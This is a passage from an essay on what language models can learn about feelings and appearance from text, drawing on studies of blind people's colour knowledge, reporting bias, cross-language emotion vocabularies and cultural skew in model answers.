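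Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that a learner could also pick up information about an animal's appearance from the many sentences that mention it, even if none of them described the animal. They used word embeddings to show that the contexts of animals' names contain this information. Their explanation is compatible with inference from an animal's kind, since a learner who groups bears with lions because people talk about them in similar ways could then infer that both have fur.

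Neither explanation works well for colour. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that the way sighted people talk is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. For example, "black sheep" is a common phrase in English, but speakers seldom say that a sheep is white.

Blind people do better with the colours of manufactured things. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Blind participants' answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, and sighted participants' answers at 0.72. Both groups gave more colours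 to objects whose makers would have a reason to make them colourful. A sighted participant said the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said such books are for children and colours catch a child's attention.

GPT-4's answers correlated with those of both groups at 0.5. When the researchers looked at the difference in the number of colours within each pair, GPT-4 agreed more with blind people (0.60) than with sighted people (0.23). They took this as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways, but the result fits at least as well with both depending on language. With only 30 pairs, the gap between the two correlations may also be partly due to chance. When asked about instruction manuals, GPT-4 began its explanation with "Most I've seen", a phrase that makes sense for the sighted people who wrote most of its training text.

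Hauptman and colleagues describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu, Peng and colleagues understood GPT-4's training to have included images. If images contributed, the comparison is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from language alone.

### The bodily side of feelings

The studies of blind people apply to feelings only by analogy, because blind people have feelings of their own. They also learn language with the help of touch and hearing. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind and sighted people differed most in how they described animals. Blind people used gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but about as often for things they could pick up. Their knowledge of appearance is therefore evidence of what language can add to other senses, which a language model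 trained only on text does not have.

The difference between animals' colours and the colours of books is still a useful guide. A blind person can work out that a fairy-tale book is colourful, because there is a reason for it to be, but they are unlikely to know any reason why elephants are grey. Much of what we know about feelings can be worked out from reasons, like the book's colours. People who are betrayed get angry because they trusted someone, and their anger leads them to accuse or avoid that person. People give such reasons all the time, so a learner with no feelings could find them in text and use them to predict how a character would react in a new situation.

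Some physical effects of feelings can't be inferred, so a learner has to find out about them from people who mention them. Embarrassment makes the face hot, and grief can feel like exhaustion. Someone who had never grieved would have no reason to expect heavy legs after losing a friend. But people often describe these effects in stock phrases. Someone who writes that their blood ran cold is rarely reporting a temperature. A model can learn that the phrase goes with fear without learning which changes in the body frightened people notice.

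GPT-4's good interoception ratings show that a model can learn from text, perhaps with some help from images, which words people connect with sensations inside the body. It can know this without having the sensations, just as blind people can know that red is more like orange than green. People who have never felt pain because of a rare inherited condition would be a closer comparison. If they could describe how different pains feel as well as other people can, language would have conveyed even the part of a feeling that seems most tied to experience.

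### What people don't write down

Even when people have the words for something, they may not write about it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) warned that how often events appear in text is a poor guide to how often they happen. They called this mismatch reporting bias. In a very large collection of text, "murdered" was much more common than "breathed". Writers assume that readers know people breathe, and mention breathing mainly when something is unusual about it.

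People also often leave out boredom because it is too ordinary to mention, envy because it is embarrassing, and quarrels because they are private. Writers don't always know what affected them, either. Wu, Wang and colleagues give the example of tiredness, which can make people irritable. Someone who sends a sharp email after a bad night's sleep will probably complain about a colleague and not mention being tired. A model trained on thousands of such emails can learn a lot about what annoys people at work but almost nothing about the effect of sleep.

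Selective reporting can distort the link between an event and a feeling, as well as how often each appears. In an invented example, 100 people are betrayed, and 30 feel mainly rage while 70 feel mainly numb. If 60% of the enraged people write about it but only 10% of the numb ones do, there will be 18 accounts of rage and 7 of numbness. Rage then appears in 72% of the accounts, although it was the main feeling for only 30% of the people.

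A model that learned these accounts perfectly would predict rage 72% of the time. A hundred times as many accounts would give the same figure, because they would still leave out the people who didn't write one. Pointwise mutual information also can't adjust for accounts that nobody wrote.

Other text can partly correct the distortion. A psychologist may have interviewed people who would never have written about their experience, and an advice columnist may tell readers that feeling nothing at first is normal. People also post things anonymously that they hide from their friends. A model trained on all this could correctly answer that many betrayed people feel numb.

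### Words for feelings in different languages

Text divides up feelings the way its language does. The 171 emotion words used to derive Claude's emotion vectors, for instance, are English. In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared 2,474 languages to see how much these divisions vary. They looked for single words that name two concepts. A Persian word, for example, can mean grief or regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, can mean grief or anxiety.

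If many languages in a family use the same word for two concepts, speakers have probably treated the two as similar. Jackson and colleagues used these shared words to build a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. The networks varied considerably, and geographically close families tended to have more similar ones, which suggests that contact between peoples affects how they group feelings. But valence and arousal helped explain the groupings across families. Languages rarely use the same word for a pleasant feeling and an unpleasant one.

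This makes valence a weak test of whether a model has learned a particular people's psychology. A model could learn to sort pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones from text in almost any language. Finer distinctions, such as whether grief is closer to regret or to anxiety, vary more between languages. But using one word for two emotions doesn't prove that speakers feel them in the same way. English speakers use "hurt" for the pain of both a broken arm and an insult, and they easily tell the two apart.

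Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the partial overlap they found between English and Chinese in language models may reflect both universal and culturally specific aspects of emotion. Another possibility is that models trained largely on English apply some of its patterns to Chinese words. The structure the two languages share inside a model would then partly reflect its mix of training text, making it weaker evidence about what English and Chinese speakers have in common. Studying two languages with enormous amounts of written text also can't show how well models represent feelings in languages that people mostly speak rather than write.

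### Which people models resemble

People who share a language may still differ in their values, and some write far more of the internet than others. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The less a country's culture resembled that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (a correlation of −0.70). The model's answers were closest to those of people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and psychologists had already criticized their own field for relying on participants from the same societies.

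The skew may come from the values of the people who design post-training and judge the answers, as well as from text. The result is from 2023, and the size of the skew may differ in current models.

A model can resemble one population in its opinions and still predict how people elsewhere differ. For example, Gemini 2.5 closely reproduced the correlations in Liu and colleagues' questionnaire data from China. But each prompt included a participant's own answers, whereas Atari and colleagues wanted to know how a model would answer without such information. A model could also predict that anxious people in China tend to be stressed, as they do elsewhere, without being able to predict how anxious or stressed people in China are on average.

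The ratings that researchers use to judge models have a similar skew. Xu, Peng and colleagues used valence and arousal ratings from 829 native English speakers in the University of Glasgow community. Their average age was under 22, and 599 were women. A model that had learned how older men in Glasgow or people in Lagos feel about words might therefore have scored lower on this test.
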